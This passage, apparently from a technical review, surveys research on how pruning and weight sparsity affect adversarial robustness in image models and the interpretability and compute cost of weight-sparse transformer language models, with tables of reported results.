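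Some kinds of images were affected more than others. In a study with 85 people, 44% of the affected ImageNet images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. This fits the expectation that a network with less capacity loses its rarer or more detailed concepts first. However, 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. Some networks may therefore just have switched from one reasonable answer to another.

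Hooker and colleagues also found that pruned networks were more sensitive to corruption, increasingly so at higher sparsity. This agrees with Diffenderfer and colleagues' results for traditional pruning. An auditor would need to check rare cases separately, because a pruned network with almost normal accuracy may have lost the concept the auditor is looking for.

### When a few neurons dominate

Deleting scattered weights leaves every neuron in place, whereas a penalty on whole neurons shrinks most of them and leaves a few with large weights. The shrunken neurons are then easy to remove, but Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that this concentration of weight gives an attacker a few very sensitive directions to exploit.

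Suppose a layer multiplies each of four numbers by its own factor. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has length 1. Dense factors of (1, 1, 1, 1) leave it unchanged, and sparse factors of (2, 0, 0, 0) turn it into (1, 0, 0, 0), which also has length 1. But if an attacker changes the first number by 0.1, the output changes by 0.1 with the dense factors and by 0.2 with the sparse ones. The sparse factors therefore double the effect of this attack without strengthening the signal from the ordinary input.

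By contrast, in the earlier example of four units with different sensitivities, spreading sensitivity evenly helped the attack because the attacker had a separate limit for each pixel and the next layer added up the units. Whether concentrating sensitivity helps or hurts robustness therefore depends on the attack and on how later layers use the units, and only tests on trained networks can show which effect is stronger.

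Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained transformers with different penalties on whole neurons, a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on photographs of house numbers. They used AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 2/255. Accuracy (in %) was:

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
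|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The strongest penalty lowered the Swin Transformer's accuracy by 1.4 points on clean images and 30 points under attack, so a general loss of ability does not explain the result. A weak attack is also unlikely to explain it, since weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are. The penalty also made ResNet18 less robust to four other attacks, including one that does not use gradients. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but left the penalty's relative effect much the same. Very mild penalties slightly improved robustness in two convolutional networks, but stronger ones reduced it.

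These results can be reconciled with those of Guo and colleagues. When an attacker can change each input by a fixed amount, the most a neuron can shift is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Removing some of a neuron's connections lowers this sum, while concentrating a layer's weights in a few neurons raises it for those neurons. In a small network, Barsbey and colleagues found that an L1 penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from the penalty on whole neurons. The L1 penalty did not help when they instead concentrated the layer's weights in a few directions that each involved many neurons.

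The two kinds of weight sparsity should affect interpretability differently, though Barsbey and colleagues did not measure it. A network that relies on fewer neurons gives an auditor fewer to examine, but if it still represents the same concepts, each neuron must represent more of them and is more likely to be polysemantic. A neuron with few incoming connections is easier to trace, which is why researchers have built weight-sparse language models for people to read. The robustness results for pruning come from image classifiers, so they do not show whether such language models are also harder to fool.

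## What weight sparsity costs in language models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with so few connections that a person can follow a computation from one neuron to the next. These models are far less efficient than ordinary ones, and they give the highest estimate so far of how much extra compute interpretability can require.

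### Training with few connections

The models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2, most with eight layers, trained on Python code written by larger language models. Each training step first updates all the weights as usual, including those at zero. It then keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero.

A connection at zero can come back later. Suppose a matrix may keep only two of its four weights, and the four are now (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0). If an update changes them to (0.8, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3), the matrix keeps the first and last, and the second is set to zero. Real updates are much smaller, but over many steps training can search for a good set of connections this way.

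The limit initially allows every weight, then tightens steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. The procedure is meant to leave each neuron at least four connections, to reduce the risk of dead neurons.

The models' activations are also limited, though less strictly than their weights. Wherever this limit applies, the model keeps the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

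### Turning interpretability into a number

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with `.add` if a variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, which they call a circuit. Its nodes are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single coordinates that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. A pruning procedure learns which nodes to delete by minimizing both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes. A deleted node is fixed at its average activation over the training data, rather than at zero, so it can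 no longer carry information about the current input.

Pruning targets a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, while guessing between two answers gives a loss of 0.69. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, so one very large circuit does not dominate it. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

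### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to draw in full. It works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

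Both neurons are interpretable units, and each has a separate job. If the second neuron failed, the model would still detect the opening mark but not its kind. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the nine that matter without knowing the task in advance. The circuit for tracking a variable's type was harder to separate, with 100 edges for seven channels. Some nodes in the string circuit also respond to other things in the training data, so even these models are not fully monosemantic.

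### Smaller circuits for far more compute

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Deleting a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The size of the advantage may depend on how researchers divide the dense model into nodes. Gao and colleagues count single coordinates of the residual stream as nodes, although there is little reason to expect a dense model to store a concept on one coordinate. Counting hidden neurons instead, as Arora and colleagues did, might reduce the advantage.

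Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, sparser models had smaller circuits but higher loss. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss, because there were more possible connections to choose from during training. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The main obstacle is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model took one day to train, a comparable sparse model would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. Training happens once, but the sparse model would also need extra compute for every answer.

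Weight sparsity is inefficient largely because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, the hardware for this performs about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a program can either multiply the zeros too or skip them on the slower hardware. In tests by Gao and colleagues, skipping was faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Training also has to calculate an update for every zero weight, since any of them might become nonzero again.

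Better software could recover some of this, and the researchers say they prioritized quick experimentation over speed. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, because any weight might have to reach any part of the chip. They therefore consider training a frontier model this way infeasible. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to pretrain a new model "a downside of our approach", which he accepts because the circuits are so clean. This is close to the view that developers should not alter the training of deployed models.

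### Two ways to express the tax

The figure of 100 to 1,000 is the extra compute needed for equal loss. The same tax can also be expressed as the extra loss at equal compute, which usually looks much smaller. Suppose that a dense model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −γ, and that a sparse model always needs k times as much compute to match it. At equal compute, the sparse model's loss is then higher by a factor of

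k^γ.

The table uses γ = 0.05 as an illustration:

| Compute needed for equal loss | Extra loss at equal compute |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1% |
| 10 times | 12% |
| 100 times | 26% |
| 1,000 times | 41% |

A model whose reported loss is only 1% higher may therefore be wasting about a fifth of its compute. For comparison, running GPT-4 with the 2024 autoencoder inserted would carry a tenfold compute penalty.

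Gao and colleagues give no single figure for the loss that sparsity adds at equal compute, but they do compare models with the same total number of weights. If the hardware multiplies zeros like any other number, these models use roughly the same compute, however sparse they are. The higher loss of the sparser models then approximates the loss added at equal compute.

An experiment with activation sparsity gives both forms from the same data. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the feed-forward layers and the number of neurons K that could be active at once. The loss was roughly proportional to

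width^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

Reducing K, the number of active neurons, from 64 to 8 at the same width raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.015, or about 3%. Keeping the loss constant instead takes about 2.3 times the width. The model with eight active neurons had to be eight times as wide as a fully dense model to reach about the same loss, but descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the dense model and 50% for guessing. Width is only a rough guide to compute, but extra width does add computation because the layer has to calculate every neuron's input before selecting the eight to keep.

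### Bridges to dense models

Since nobody is likely to deploy a weight-sparse frontier model, Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges. Before every attention and feed-forward block, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back.

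Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through, and rewards outputs that match the original dense model's. Without the hybrid runs, the two models could represent similar information at each layer but use it differently.

A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. For a string that opened with a double quotation mark, the researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark. The translated edit made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second task, the model had to write a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. A similar edit shifted the dense model's answer in the intended direction, though less steeply.

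These results come from two simple tasks in a four-layer model, and the researchers call them preliminary. An edit can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the dense model does not normally use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues warned about other interventions. Bridges would be more convincing if the sparse circuit also predicted the dense model's mistakes.

For larger models, Gao and colleagues propose two ways to limit the compute needed. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and look for patterns that might recur in frontier models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The second would take less compute, but researchers could not use the sparse model to explain behavior outside that set.

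### A failure predicted from a circuit

The researchers found a weakness they had not been looking for by reading another circuit. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested. In the sparse model, one attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

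An average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the list. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens gives 1/20 = 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 2/20 = 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens gives 2/40 = 0.05, the same as the short flat list. The circuit should therefore misclassify long nested lists as flat.

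Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned sparse model, and it did fail on long lists. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier code comment would make the model treat a flat list as nested, and it did so. Dense models of similar capability, whose circuits nobody had traced, made the same mistake on long lists.

This is good evidence that an interpretable model can help people find weaknesses, including in models they cannot interpret, but it does not show that interpretable models are more robust. The sparse model had units that people could understand, and it still gave the wrong answer, though people could see why from those units. A developer could use the finding to add long lists to the training data, but the researchers did not test a fix.

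### Small circuits that mislead

The bracket circuit predicted how the whole model would behave on new inputs, but Drori (2026) found in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that small circuits do not always do this. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference in size was smaller.

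Drori then used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruned model gave the required word a probability of about 95% with only around 30 nodes. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have built a mechanism from parts that normally did something else.

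Circuits for sensible tasks could also be misleading. One task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The right answer depends on the first name, but the two people in the pruning examples always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences.

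Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average activity. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Pruning can also exploit normalization, which scales up the remaining activity and can turn a weak signal into a confident answer. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits grew much larger.

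These results count against the pruning method and against using circuit size as the only measure, but they do not show that sparse training fails to make models easier to understand. Gao and colleagues had warned that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness. A better comparison would measure the sizes of circuits that predict behaviour on new inputs equally well in both kinds of model. Nobody seems to have checked whether the 16-fold advantage would remain in such a comparison.

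### Interpreting single weights

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to study single weights across ordinary text, without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave those places in the text to a separate language model, which generated short candidate rules for when each weight matters.

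To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If removing the weight completely raises the loss by D, and keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of d, then

recovery = 1 − d/D.

They repeated the test with the weight kept only where the rule did not apply. A good rule gives high recovery in the first test and low recovery in the second. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". Keeping the weight only at those words recovered 100% of its effect, and keeping it only at other words recovered none.

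A weight passed if a rule recovered at least 75% of its effect in the first test and at most 25% in the second. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
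| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The strictest test is the most informative, because almost all the apparently interpretable weights in the dense models fail it. Sparse models have a large advantage, but at least 85% of their nonzero weights also fail this test. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 points on less strict tests, but never changed the order of the four models.

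Most rules depend only on particular words near the current position, so they would probably fail to describe a weight that matters inside an open string, even if its role were clear. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does there. In one neuron that responds to numbers, the nine incoming weights had different roles, such as detecting numbers with one, two or three digits. A single label for the neuron would hide these differences.

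### Cheaper ways to get sparse weights

A year after OpenAI's work, Barez and colleagues still say it is difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019, has 124 million weights.

It may be cheaper to start from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse ones:

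W ≈ AB.

The numbers passed from A to B act as new units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and then adjusted the remaining weights with further training. They compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights:

| Model | Training text (million tokens) | Loss |
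|---|---|---|
| Decomposed GPT-2, before adjustment | 4.2 | 3.90 |
| Decomposed GPT-2, after adjustment | 20.6 | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 | 3.45 |

The decomposition needed about 140 times less text for the same loss, not counting the text that originally trained GPT-2. But about one weight in three remained, so these models are far denser than the sparsest ones from OpenAI. On two of four tasks, deleting the circuit found in the sparse model trained from scratch hardly affected that model's performance, so it may be a weak example of sparse training. Yan and colleagues caution that their new units are not necessarily independent or monosemantic. They have applied the method to a single matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, but errors would build up if every matrix at that scale were replaced.

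Sparsity chosen for efficiency can save compute. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that, with limited training data, sparse language models matched dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports about 20% faster processing for a 2-billion-parameter model trained with an L1 penalty. Neither result shows that a person could read the model. Together, the results suggest that the compute overhead of 100 to 1,000 times comes from the extreme and irregular sparsity that readable circuits seem to need, and would not apply to every sparse model.

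### Robustness at equal loss

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how robust weight-sparse and dense language models are at equal loss. The closest evidence is the failure on long lists, which affected both kinds. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested OpenAI's sparse model on unfamiliar text. Its loss rose from 2.34 on Python code to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but they had no matching dense model for comparison. In image models, *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed withstood attacks better than dense ones at nearly every strength tested, but this is weak evidence about language models with 99.9% removed.

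Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models, so other researchers could train dense models to the same loss on similar code and measure how much accuracy each model loses when the code contains misleading comments, renamed variables or very long lists. They could then search for the most damaging changes to each model separately.

A second comparison should match compute. Even if a sparse model were more robust than a dense one with the same loss, a developer might gain more robustness by using the same compute for a much larger dense model or for adversarial training.
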